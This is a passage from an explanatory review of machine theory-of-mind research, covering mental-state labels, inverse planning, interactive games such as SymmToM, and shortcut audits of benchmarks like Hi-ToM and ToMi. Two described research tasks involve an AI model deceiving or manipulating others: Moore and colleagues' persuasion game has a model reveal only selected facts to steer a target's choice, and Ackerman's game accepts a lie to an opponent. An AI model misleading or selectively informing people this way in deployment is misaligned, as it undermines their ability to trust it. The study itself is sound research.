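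The argument's description of a system trained on one task doesn't fit large language models, which learn mainly by predicting ordinary writing, without anyone having to label the mental states in it. Novels, letters and arguments are full of people who misunderstand each other, so a model that keeps track of who knows what should predict such writing better.

Aru and colleagues themselves supplied evidence for this reply. Deaf children whose parents are not fluent in sign language develop theory of mind much later, and their progress depends on learning to sign. Language training improves performance on theory-of-mind tasks. Aru and colleagues knew of no evidence that an understanding of false belief can develop without language, and suggested that agents might need the abilities of large language models. They also proposed varying how often words like "know", "think" and "believe" appear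 in a model's training text and measuring what it learns about minds, an experiment that would be unethical with children.

Aru and Vicente had been more pessimistic. Based on theories that meaningful communication depends on mindreading, they concluded that training on huge amounts of text would never produce agents able to communicate meaningfully with people. Chatbots have made that conclusion hard to defend in any everyday sense of "communicate".

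The reply weakens the general argument without defeating it. A rule that solves the Sally-Anne task is little help in continuing a detective novel, so simple rules would have to handle far more situations. But the second premise still holds, because training rewards only accurate prediction. On any particular test, a model may do well by recalling similar published stories. The reply also doesn't cover whatever chatbots learn in their later training with labels and rewards.

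### Who supplies the labels

A written story's labels come from its writer. Sally believes the marble is in the basket because the writer decided that she does. She has no mind outside the story, so the writer cannot be wrong about her. The text may still fail to convey what the writer intended, as some of DynToM's scenes do. It is also unverified whether a real person in the same position would believe the same thing.

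A simulator computes its labels from rules, as ExploreToM does for its characters. These labels are exact and take almost no effort to produce, but nobody has checked that people form beliefs by the same rules. People may forget, doubt or guess, whereas a simulated character typically believes whatever it last saw or heard.

Annotators watch or read about someone and record what they think that person believes or wants. They use their own theory of mind to do this, so their labels contain information about them as well as about the person observed. A model trained on these labels learns to agree with onlookers, who may all be wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites evidence that such judgements vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in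 a 1974 study, people disagreed about which choice in a betting puzzle was rational.

With self-report, the label comes from the person instead of an onlooker. But people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people don't notice some of their own biases. In the 1974 study, some participants reversed their judgement of what was rational after the researchers argued for the other answer. Asking at a different time, or in different words, could have produced a different label.

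Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024) tried a machine version of self-report in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, which also tests Rabinowitz and colleagues' suggestion about knowledge of one's own mind. Their system searches for a target on a grid and keeps a running estimate of its location. It records its own estimates and movements, then trains a second network on them to predict the beliefs and goals of others. The method needs no data on anyone else's beliefs, but it assumes that others think much as the system does.

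Learning to predict beliefs helped the system predict where others were heading, though usually not by much. Across all test cases, the largest gain was 1.9 percentage points, from 67.6% to 69.5%. Accuracy rose by as much as 7 points, from 51.1% to 58.2%, when the observed agent could not see its target and its behaviour therefore depended most on its beliefs. The benefit was greatest with a moderate amount of training data and shrank as the data grew. It persisted despite some differences between the system and the agents it watched. However, the system had perfect access to its own estimates, which people do not have to their own beliefs.

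### Behaviour fits too many minds

Without labels, an observer has only behaviour as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot identify what a person wants from behaviour without making assumptions about how rational that person is.

They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's good sense, biases and errors. Applying p to R gives the person's policy, π = p(R), which specifies what they would do in every situation. The observer has to infer p and R from π.

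The central theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. Suppose Sally walks to the basket. The natural explanation is that she wants her marble and thinks it is there. At least three others fit everything she does equally well:

- She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
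- She wants to do precisely what she does, action by action, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the exact opposite and reliably picks the worst action for her purposes.

Watching Sally for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three odd explanations either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A short program can turn π into any of the three odd explanations. Every explanation of Sally must contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much shorter than these three. If K stands for complexity and (p₀, 0) for the explanation by habit, then K(p₀, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every pair (p, R) that fits, where c is small in any reasonable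 programming language.

The natural explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify where Sally goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. They do show that every explanation has a counterpart of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and plans in reverse, so favoring simpler explanations is not enough to determine whether Sally wants something or its opposite.

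People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that they cannot have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

This result doesn't support dropping the labels and training a model only on observations of people. Labels are one way to supply the missing assumptions, although they also bring in the labeller's own. Speech helps only if the observer assumes that people mostly mean what they say, because saying "I thought it was in the basket" is one more action that the planner must account for.

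The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of Sally's actions, because every explanation that fits π predicts the same ones, but it matters to anyone who wants to help her. A helper who thought Sally wanted the opposite of what she wants would hide the marble. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits Sally's behaviour gives the helper at least half the maximum possible regret.

### Inverse planning

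Inverse planning starts from an explicit assumption of this kind, that people choose actions which make sense given their beliefs and desires. The observer lists hypotheses about a person's mental state, works out how probable each one makes the observed action, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(h | a) = P(a | h) P(h) / Σ P(a | h′) P(h′)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *a* is the action, and the sum is over all hypotheses. The method needs no examples with labelled mental states.

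*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) gives the example of a person choosing lunch. From the first room she can see only a Chinese restaurant, which is open. She walks on until she sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food, though a Mexican restaurant is also open. The best explanation is that she likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. To apply Bayes' rule to her first move, suppose that "prefers Japanese" and "prefers Chinese" start out equally likely, and that the probability of her walking away from the Chinese restaurant is 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. After she walks away, the probability that she prefers Japanese food is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

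Researchers traditionally had to write down every hypothesis and probability by hand, which is manageable for three restaurants but impractical for an ordinary conversation. Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o propose twenty hypotheses and estimate how likely each action was under each one. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the combined method gave the right hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly, less than the 5% it would get from an even spread, and 11.9% when prompted to reason through the steps. When the restaurant was open and she turned back anyway, the combined method rightly gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%. The experiment used one small scenario and a model that is now old, so the advantage over direct questioning may well have shrunk.

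*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot and a person building a structure that each sees from a different side. A language model predicts what the person would do under each goal they might have, then compares the predictions with what the person did.

Inverse planning does not need labels for training, but evaluating it still does, and Gelpí and colleagues had to decide which of the twenty hypotheses was right. The method also relies on the assumption that people choose sensibly. Mao and colleagues object that limited information, thinking and time restrict people's rationality, and that existing versions of the method do not account for this properly. Random mistakes do little damage to the inference, but someone who repeats the same mistake can appear to want its result.

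### Supervising beliefs and desires directly

Some recent work instead gives belief and desire labels a larger role. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulate pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. One part of their network estimates desires from ten past trips. Another estimates beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones, since someone who suddenly stops going to a favourite café may think it has shut. A final part predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current path.

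This design lets a researcher edit a belief or desire and see how the prediction changes, which ToMnet's unlabelled summaries do not allow. It also improved accuracy on patterns of false belief that were absent from training. After seeing the full path, a network trained on the same trips without mental-state labels predicted 41.3% of destinations correctly. Adding the labels raised this to 43.6%, and forcing the prediction through explicit beliefs and desires raised it to 51.9%. An inverse planner reached 94.4%, but the researchers had given it the simulator's rule that people take nearly the shortest route. With only half the path visible, the planner scored 34.0% and the network with explicit beliefs and desires scored 34.4%.

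The network was weakest at inferring beliefs. It was right 76.1% of the time about whether a pedestrian thought a place was open, but always answering "open" would be right at least 79% of the time, since at most five of the 24 places are ever in doubt. A fairer measure is the F1 score for places believed closed, which combines the share of them the network found with how often its "closed" answers were right. The network scored 33.3%, while always answering "open" would score zero.

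Aru and colleagues recommend removing the component that is supposed to represent a mental state and checking whether performance suffers. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief component, the accuracy of the predicted destinations changed by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire component reduced it substantially. They also edited the estimates. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated desires moved 14 to 34 points of probability towards the new kind of destination, but marking the true destination as closed in the estimated beliefs lowered its probability by only about 2 points. The network therefore made little use of beliefs, even with perfect labels. The simulation may be partly responsible, since false beliefs were rare in it and the path often revealed the destination.

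Doering and colleagues agree with the critics that real data contain no true labels for beliefs or desires. For real pedestrians, they propose indirect evidence, such as a change of route made only after a transport operator announces a disruption. A researcher could then edit the model's estimate of what travellers believe about the service and compare the predicted change in their routes with the actual change after the announcement.

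## The case for testing models as participants

In Doering and colleagues' proposal, a transport operator announces a disruption, and the travellers' changes of route are evidence of what they believe. A participant can make such an announcement, while a researcher who only watches travellers has to wait for one. Advocates of testing models as participants think that choosing when and how to intervene is part of theory of mind, and that a test without this choice omits much of what people use theory of mind for.

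*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual tests "spectatorial" because test-takers predict the outcome of situations they have no part in. Psychologists noticed the same limitation in tests of children and apes and designed others in which the subject has to act. In one, a child sees an experimenter struggling to open one of two boxes and can help by unlocking the right one. Researchers later adapted the task for great apes.

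### What taking part adds

Consider again the colleague at the locked door, patting her pockets. A written test would say where her keys are and ask where she thinks they are. Someone who passes her in the corridor faces a different problem:

- His own information is limited. He may have seen some keys in the kitchen without knowing whose they were, so he has to keep track of his own ignorance as well as hers. ToMnet, by contrast, saw the whole grid.
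- He can choose what to look at or ask. He might ask what she has lost or go back to check the kitchen, and some of these choices would tell him more than others.
- What he does affects her mind. If he mentions the keys in the kitchen, she will probably stop searching her pockets, and if he turns out to be wrong, she may trust him less next time.
- He can adapt over time. By the third time this happens, he may know that she tends to leave her keys in the kitchen.
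- Nobody asks him what she believes. He could walk past without thinking about her beliefs at all.

Gong and colleagues write that a participant must anticipate, adapt to and influence the other person's mental state. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* makes continual updating from experience its first principle, because children build their understanding of others over years of varied interactions.

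Few tests include all five features. In Riemer and colleagues' game, an opponent who always plays Rock gives a model something to adapt to but has no mind to influence. Static tests can include some of the features, for instance by leaving facts out of a story so that the model's information is limited too.

### Choosing an informative act

Suppose Mia walks to the left cupboard in her kitchen. She may want tea and think it is there, or want coffee and think it is there. If the two explanations were equally likely before she moved, they are still equally likely afterwards, because she would go left in either case.

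Now tell her that the tea is in the right cupboard. If she wants tea, she turns right with probability 0.9. If she wants coffee, the probability is only 0.1. When she turns right, Bayes' rule gives:

P(tea | right) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If she keeps going left instead, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.9 that she wants coffee. So the speaker can work out in advance that the remark will be informative however she reacts.

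However, an observer who saw someone else tell Mia about the tea would learn exactly as much, because the calculation depends on what she heard and did, not on who spoke. The participant's advantage is that it can choose the informative act. Telling her that the kettle has boiled would probably reveal nothing, since she would go left whichever drink she wanted. A static test could list both remarks and ask which would reveal more about her wishes, but the model would then learn from the question that her wishes were worth investigating.

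Intervening also doesn't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Their theorem applies even to an observer who knows how Mia would react to every possible remark. The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 rest on the assumption that she believes what she hears and goes where she expects to find what she wants. If she wanted tea but thought the speaker was joking, she would carry on to the left and he would wrongly conclude that she wanted coffee.

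Moore and colleagues designed a game in which success depends on asking good questions. A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The target will switch to the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but will prefer a different one if it learns everything. The persuader has to work out what the target knows and values, then reveal only some of the facts.

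In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information, and changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its own values. In the oracle condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other condition, it had to find out. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when it could see this information, but no better than chance when it couldn't. People did moderately well in both conditions.

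Although o3 is no longer a current model, the contrast supports testing models as participants. The model could use information about the target when it was available but failed to obtain it by asking. A story followed by a question cannot reveal this weakness because it gives the model all the evidence upfront. Moore and colleagues attribute the failure to difficulty planning several steps ahead, so it may not be a failure to understand minds.

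### Noticing that someone's beliefs matter

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory-of-mind tasks into two steps. The first is to decide whether to model another mind and, if so, which order of belief the situation calls for. The second is to reason about that mind.

A written question often directs the model to consider particular people's beliefs. For example, "Where does John think Mary will go for ice cream?" names both people and specifies the order of belief. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model would have considered anyone's beliefs without the prompt.

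People can get the first step, deciding whether to consider what someone else is thinking, wrong in two ways. They may forget that a colleague hasn't heard about a cancelled meeting and let her travel to it for nothing, or they may look for a hidden motive behind every short email, wasting time and sometimes taking offence without reason. A test made up entirely of questions about beliefs detects neither mistake, and a model that treated every situation as a puzzle about beliefs would do well on it.

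But a test can avoid hinting that beliefs matter without making the model a participant. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) mentions SimpleToM, a benchmark in which models predict what characters will do in scenarios that avoid explicit words for mental states. An interactive test can also contain the hint in its rules. If a game offers "tell your teammate what is in the box" as a possible move, the player can guess that the teammate may not know. Wagner and colleagues' distinction is therefore a reason to leave out the hint, and making the model a participant is only one way to do that.

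### SymmToM, a game of sharing information

Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, built a game in which every agent is a participant. (Sclar later led the work on ExploreToM.) In most earlier research the machine either watched others or had a fixed role, such as a speaker whose partner could only listen. The game, SymmToM, gives every agent the same abilities, and its design follows four conditions:

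1. All agents have the same set of possible actions.
2. No agent can observe everything.
3. Each agent can observe at least something about the others, since otherwise it would have no basis for guessing what they know.
4. Gathering information pays off, and doing it as well as possible requires reasoning about what others know. Formally, the best policy must differ from every policy that uses only an agent's observations and its memory of its own knowledge. The researchers call this more limited kind of policy "zeroth-order".

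Three or four agents move around a square grid 6 or 12 squares wide. They start with equal shares of the pieces of information, such as two each for three agents and six pieces, and everyone knows who started with what. On each turn, an agent can move one square and say one piece it knows, which only agents on neighbouring squares hear. Everyone can see the whole grid, so an agent may notice two others standing together without knowing what they told each other.

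An agent earns a point for each new piece it hears and a point for each listener who learns something new from it. An agent that has collected every piece can step onto its own "recharge base" for a large bonus (12 points with three agents and six pieces). It then forgets everything except the pieces it started with. Without this forgetting, the agents could gather in one place, share everything and have nothing left to do.

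An agent therefore benefits from knowing what others know. It gains nothing by repeating a piece of information its neighbours already have, and it should approach someone who has the piece it is missing.

### Keeping track of who knows what

The researchers gave some of the agents a matrix K, with a row for each piece and a column for each agent. In Red's matrix, K_ij = 1 means that Red thinks agent *j* knows piece *i*. A fixed rule updates it every turn:

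K_ij(t) = (F_ij or S_ij or K_ij(t − 1)) and not (B_j and E_j)

F records the pieces each agent started with, and S records what each has just learned. B_j is 1 if agent *j* is on its base, and E_j is 1 if it has every piece. An agent counts as knowing a piece if it started with that piece, has just learned it or already knew it. But if the agent has just used its base, the rule clears its column, and F restores its original pieces on the next turn.

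The difficulty is in working out S, which combines three kinds of evidence. If Red says piece 1 while Blue is next to it, Red records that Blue knows piece 1. If Red hears Blue say piece 3 and sees Green next to Blue, Red records that Green knows it too, even if Green is too far away for Red to hear. Red also has to decide what to record when Blue and Green meet out of earshot, and the researchers tried three approaches:

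- The conservative version records nothing.
- The greedy version assumes that each agent said whatever the fewest of its listeners already knew, since this earns the most points at once.
- The estimated version uses a small neural network to give each piece a probability. If two agents next to Green each had a 0.5 chance of saying piece 4, the probability that Green heard it is 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

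The learning agents were all trained with MADDPG, a reinforcement learning method. During training, it evaluates each agent's moves using information about all the agents, but in play each agent acts only on what it can observe. The basic version has no memory, so it cannot keep track of which pieces it has heard. Another version has a general-purpose memory, and the three above use the matrix. An oracle version receives the true state of everyone's knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also scripted agents that do not learn. These go to the centre and recite their pieces in rotation until they know everything, then visit their bases and return.

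### What the agents achieved

The researchers tested twelve combinations of grid size, number of agents and number of pieces, with nine training runs of 60,000 games for each kind of learning agent. These are the average rewards per agent in four of the twelve:

| Version | 3 agents, width 6, 3 pieces | 3 agents, width 6, 6 pieces | 3 agents, width 12, 6 pieces | 4 agents, width 12, 12 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
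| No memory | 40 | 18 | 33 | 14 |
| General memory | 39 | 19 | 24 | 16 |
| Matrix, conservative | 36 | 26 | 55 | 16 |
| Matrix, greedy | 37 | 26 | 61 | 16 |
| Matrix, estimated | 41 | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| Oracle | 42 | 48 | 40 | 33 |
| Fixed script | 39 | 53 | 58 | 99 |

Across all twelve settings, the oracle version earned an average of 127% more than the version without memory. The best matrix version in each setting earned an average of 42% more than the one with general memory. Sclar and colleagues conclude that modelling others' knowledge helps, but that the game is still an open challenge because the other versions fall short of the oracle.

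The first conclusion is less certain than it appears from these averages. The matrix includes a column for the agent itself, and an agent without memory has no record of which pieces it has collected. The oracle's advantage therefore combines the effects of having information about others and about itself. Testing a version given only a record of its own pieces would have separated the two effects.

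The conservative and greedy versions allow a cleaner comparison, because they differ only in how they handle conversations the agents did not hear. Inferring what was said in them is the part of the game most like working out what Sally believes. Averaged over the twelve settings, the conservative and greedy versions earned about 32 and 33 points respectively, so the greedy guesses added very little. The researchers wrote the rules for the rest of the matrix by hand, so the agents had to learn how to use the matrix but not how to work out who knew what.

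The script is a bigger problem because its agents track only their own pieces, yet they beat the oracle version in nine of the twelve settings and earned three times as much reward in the largest. This is probably partly because they all follow the same routine and so reliably meet in the centre. The result doesn't violate the fourth condition, since the best possible policy might do better still by considering what others know, but it shows that an agent can earn a high reward in SymmToM without modelling anyone else. The oracle's score is also not an upper limit, because the learning method often failed to make good use of perfect information.

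Sclar and colleagues also staged situations by controlling or immobilising the other agents, as a puppeteer does in the Sally-Anne task. In a test of second-order reasoning, the tested agent had to head for the place where another agent was going. The different versions of the agent succeeded 69% to 76% of the time, and the version without memory scored 74%. An agent that cannot remember who has learned what is unlikely to be reasoning about nested beliefs, so the agents may have succeeded just by following the only other agent that moved. On a simpler test of whether an agent remembered a piece of information it had heard, the oracle version failed every time on the small grid because it went to a different agent that also had something to offer.

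The agents were small networks trained from scratch, so none of these scores applies to LLMs. The researchers did not try more than four agents because the experiments took about 4,500 hours of computing.

### Placing language models in a situation

Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) called for similar tests of language models in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*. They call a model "situated" if it is an agent in a physical environment and interacts with others. They reviewed 21 benchmarks using seven categories of mental state that psychologists had compiled from tests of young children: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or otherwise sense) and non-literal communication, such as sarcasm or lying.

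Most of the benchmarks focused on beliefs and intentions, and only three treated the tested model as an active agent. Two of the three used a simulated 3D world, but the review's table still classifies the model's task in them as inference. It classifies the task in the third, SymmToM, as learning to act among other agents. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* later updated the table. It counts an agent as a "social interactor" only if it engages with people or other agents through actions it generates.

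Ma and colleagues give three reasons for situated testing. First, it covers more of theory of mind. When two people can see different things, written stories tend to just state that one of them did not see something, and they make it hard to test whether agents can coordinate. Second, researchers can use a simulator to create scenarios that are unlikely to be in the training data. Third, they can randomise the layout and events on a large scale, which makes shortcuts harder to find, though Ma and colleagues acknowledge that careless designs will still contain some.

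Only the first reason supports testing models as participants, and it does so only in part. Coordination requires a partner, but a simulator can produce new, randomised material for observers just as easily, as ExploreToM does with stories.

The pilot study by Ma and colleagues illustrates the difference. It used MiniGrid, a simple grid world, for nine tasks covering the seven categories, along with a check on whether the model could follow movements. Each had 100 examples. In the first-order belief task, Green puts a ball in Room 2 while Red watches. Red goes into Room 1 and shuts the door, and Green moves the ball to Room 3. The model then sees one map with the ball in Room 2 and another with it in Room 3, and has to choose the one that matches Red's belief.

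Some of the other tasks have no counterpart in the Sally-Anne tradition. In the percepts task, the model infers from an agent's route whether the agent could see everything or only the nearest few squares, because an agent with a narrow view is more likely to walk into a dead end. In the knowledge task, the model infers whether the agent knew where an object was. An agent that goes straight to the object probably knew, while one that searches room after room probably didn't.

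GPT-4 did best on a task about longer-term intentions, where it identified an agent's current subgoal 91% of the time, or 96% after seeing one solved example. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were weaker on preferences, limited perception, missing knowledge and higher-order beliefs. These weaknesses are hard to interpret because the models sometimes misread the grid. Without a solved example, GPT-4 correctly identified which object an agent had ended up closer to only 83% of the time. A model that misreads Red's position may choose the wrong map even if it could otherwise infer Red's beliefs.

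The pilot study was also a static test with the model as an observer. The model read a description of the grid and a finished list of moves, then replied with a single letter. Ma and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. It shows that a simple grid world can supply questions about all seven categories, but it provides no evidence about how a model behaves as a participant.

### Ask, tell or pass

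Ackerman presents a text-based game as an answer to Ma and colleagues' call. The model plays a character with a teammate and one or more opponents, in a room where people come and go and move objects between containers. At the end of each scenario, the model learns which character will have to name the contents of a certain container. A correct answer earns that character's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask someone for information or tell someone what it knows, either of which carries a half-point penalty, or it can pass without penalty.

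If the model has to answer but left the room while its teammate and an opponent were still inside, the model should pay to ask its teammate, because the two may have changed the contents. If the teammate has to answer and missed a swap, the model should tell them. If the teammate already knows, the model should pass. It should also pass if an opponent has to answer and is mistaken, although Ackerman also accepts a lie.

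Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the four tasks. Some newer ones matched people at judging what others knew or believed, but none did notably better than chance at recognising their own ignorance. When models could reason in writing first, the best were nearly perfect on all four tasks. The ten human participants came from online groups about AI alignment, so Ackerman used their results only to confirm that the scenarios were clear and the tasks possible.

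Models' weakness in recognising their own ignorance is the best evidence here for what participation adds. In most written tests the model is not a character, so nothing depends on what it has failed to see. The weakness exists possibly because a written story normally contains the answer to any question about it, so a model may rarely need to notice that it lacks the answer. A static test could include the question "Do you know what is in the bag?", but that would prompt the model to consider its own ignorance. In Ackerman's game, the model has to notice that it lacks information before it can decide to give something up to get it.

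The game still leaves out much of human interaction. Each scenario is separate and ends with one choice, so the model cannot learn about a teammate over several rounds. It also never deals with a teammate who misunderstands what it says. Riemer and colleagues' repeated games add adaptation over time, and *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment.

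## Do high scores on static tests come from shortcuts?

Even if static tests leave out much of what a participant does, they could still measure whether a model can work out what people believe, but only if models don't pass them with shortcuts. Researchers have checked for shortcuts by altering the stories to see whether a model's answers change as they should. They have also written shortcuts as short programs and counted how many questions the programs get right.

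### Early warnings from altered stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories and gave them to GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4. In one original story, Sam cannot see inside a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", so she should believe it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

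Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score, because a machine that had only memorised easy multiplications would also score well until it was tested on a problem like 213 × 261.

*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea on a larger scale. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) GPT-4 scored 97.5% on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, and 0% when the characters put the object *on* the containers, where anyone could see it. An older model did worse than GPT-4 on the standard story but scored 67% and 71% on these altered versions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models learn to predict a surprise because people rarely write down the obvious.

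However, a wrong answer to an altered story does not prove that the model used a shortcut. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container stories a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could fail to make this inference and still reason correctly about beliefs.

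Newer models have mostly overcome the problem. De Haan and colleagues tested models on seven rewritten variants based on Ullman's alterations. The models still failed two of them, the one with transparent containers and the one with objects on top of things. On the other five, Claude scored 100% when it reasoned first and about 70% when it did not.

### Auditing a dataset

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves. They trained a model on Hi-ToM, a set of Sally-Anne-style stories with multiple-choice questions that *HI-TOM* (2023) introduced to test deeply nested beliefs. The trained model got more than 95% of third- and fourth-order questions right but only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones, and its written reasoning was incoherent. The researchers then checked the questions by hand and found a simple rule that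 gives the right answer to nearly all of them.

They then developed an audit for other datasets. One part looks for rules:

1. The researchers draw a small sample of questions, spread evenly over the types of question, orders of belief and correct answers.
2. They ask a language model to suggest rules that might give the right answers, such as "choose the last place mentioned".
3. They write each rule as a short program and run it on questions that were not in the sample.
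4. They accept a rule as a plausible shortcut if A(h) − A₀ ≥ 0.2 and the difference is statistically significant. A(h) is the share of questions the rule gets right. A₀ is the score from guessing at random or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that Hi-ToM has 15 options per question, so guessing gets about 6.7% right. When all answers are equally common, a rule has to get about 27% of Hi-ToM questions right to count as a shortcut, compared with 70% for yes-or-no questions.

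The other part of the audit looks for superficial clues in the wording, such as the length of an option or how many words it shares with the story. For each feature Z, the researchers calculate its mutual information with Y, which records whether the option is correct:

I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) log [p(z,y) / (p(z) p(y))]

They divide this by the entropy of Y, which measures how uncertain Y is to begin with. The result runs from 0, when the feature provides no information about Y, to 1, when it determines Y. They average the results over all the features and flag a dataset if the average is at least 0.15. If each question has two options and the longer one is right 80% of the time, length scores 0.28. At 70%, it scores 0.12.

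Averaging can hide a strong clue, since a score of 0.28 for length and zero for two other features gives an average of only 0.09. The search for rules also finds only those the language model proposes. A dataset that passes may therefore still contain shortcuts, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

Four of the eight datasets failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM. The four that passed were OpenToM (stories written by a language model), ToMATO (conversations), and MMToM and MuMA-ToM (text combined with video).

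### The rule that solves Hi-ToM

The rule for Hi-ToM is to find the outermost character, the one named first in the question, and answer with the place where the object was when that character left. Here is an invented story in the same style:

1. Nora, Ben, Carla and Dev are in the study. The scarf is in the drawer.
2. Nora moves the scarf to the trunk and leaves.
3. Ben moves it to the basket and leaves.
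4. Carla moves it to the shelf and leaves.
5. Dev moves it to the wardrobe and leaves.

The question is "Where does Nora think Ben thinks Carla thinks Dev thinks the scarf is?" Nora put the scarf in the trunk while the other three watched, and she doesn't know about the later moves. The answer is the trunk, because as far as she knows, they all think it is there and think that the others do too.

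The rule gives the same answer because the scarf was in the trunk when Nora left. It doesn't use the names Ben, Carla and Dev, so the answer would be the same whichever names followed Nora's. Zhong and colleagues report that the rule correctly answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

The rule fails if the names come in the opposite order, as in "Where does Dev think Carla thinks Ben thinks Nora thinks the scarf is?" The answer is still the trunk, because the others saw Nora leave while the scarf was there, but the rule gives the wardrobe. If the rule really scores 99%, Hi-ToM's higher-order questions must rarely take this form.

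The rule also does not specify which departure to use when a character leaves more than once. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a Hi-ToM story in which the outermost character, Oliver, leaves three times. The rule works if applied to his first departure but not to his last.

A related shortcut may explain why higher-order questions can be easier. In a simple story like the one about the scarf, the correct answer is always where the object was when the first of the *named* characters left. The more characters a question names, the more likely it is to include the first of all the characters to leave. With five characters and names chosen at random, the chance of including that character is 20% for a first-order question and 80% for a fourth-order one. A model that always answered with the object's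 location at the first departure would do well on fourth-order questions and badly on first-order ones. Hi-ToM's own stories are more complicated, so this is only a rough account.

The shortcut explanation fits an experiment by Sarangi and Salam (2025) in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on only the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM. The model then scored 86% on fourth-order questions, 73% on third-order, 53% on second-order and 35% on first-order questions, where it had scored 66% before this training. A model that had learned to follow nested beliefs should have scored highest on first-order questions, which involve only one belief.

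### Finding a shortcut does not show that a model used it

Zhong and colleagues also describe rules for the other three datasets that failed:

| Dataset | Type of question | Rule | Accuracy on these questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | "In which room …?" | Name the only room, or the most prominent one | 98% |
| ExploreToM | Which container | Name the last container mentioned | 72% |
| ToMi | Contains "really" or "now" | Name the last container | 100% |
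| ToMi | Asks about the beginning | Name the first container | 98% |
| FANToM | "Does this person know …?" | Say yes if the name appears in the excerpt | 85% |
| FANToM | Two options about a fact | Reject the option containing "does not provide" | 100% |

The two ExploreToM rules together get 87% of the dataset right, and a third rule for questions about the beginning raises this to 91%. ExploreToM searches for stories that a language model gets wrong, but it doesn't exclude stories that a simple rule gets right. Stories in which people hold different beliefs are also uncommon unless a researcher selects for them. When Sclar and colleagues generated simple stories at random, at least 78% contained no question whose answer depended on which character it was about.

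Some of these rules are hardly shortcuts. ToMi's questions about where something "really" is, or where it was at the beginning, are the reality and memory controls from the Sally-Anne task. Naming the last container is the right way to answer where the object is now. A model can use such rules to get a high overall score without reasoning about beliefs, but that does not show that the belief questions are faulty. The rule for ExploreToM's containers is more worrying, because it gives the same answer whatever the characters believe.

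A model also doesn't necessarily follow a rule just because one exists. Lu and colleagues generated new fourth-order questions with Hi-ToM's own program, and GPT-4o got only 46% of them right. A model using a rule as good as Zhong and colleagues' would have done far better. Across the four datasets that failed, the shortcuts beat GPT-4o by more than ten points. Zhong and colleagues accept these datasets for evaluation and object mainly to training on them.

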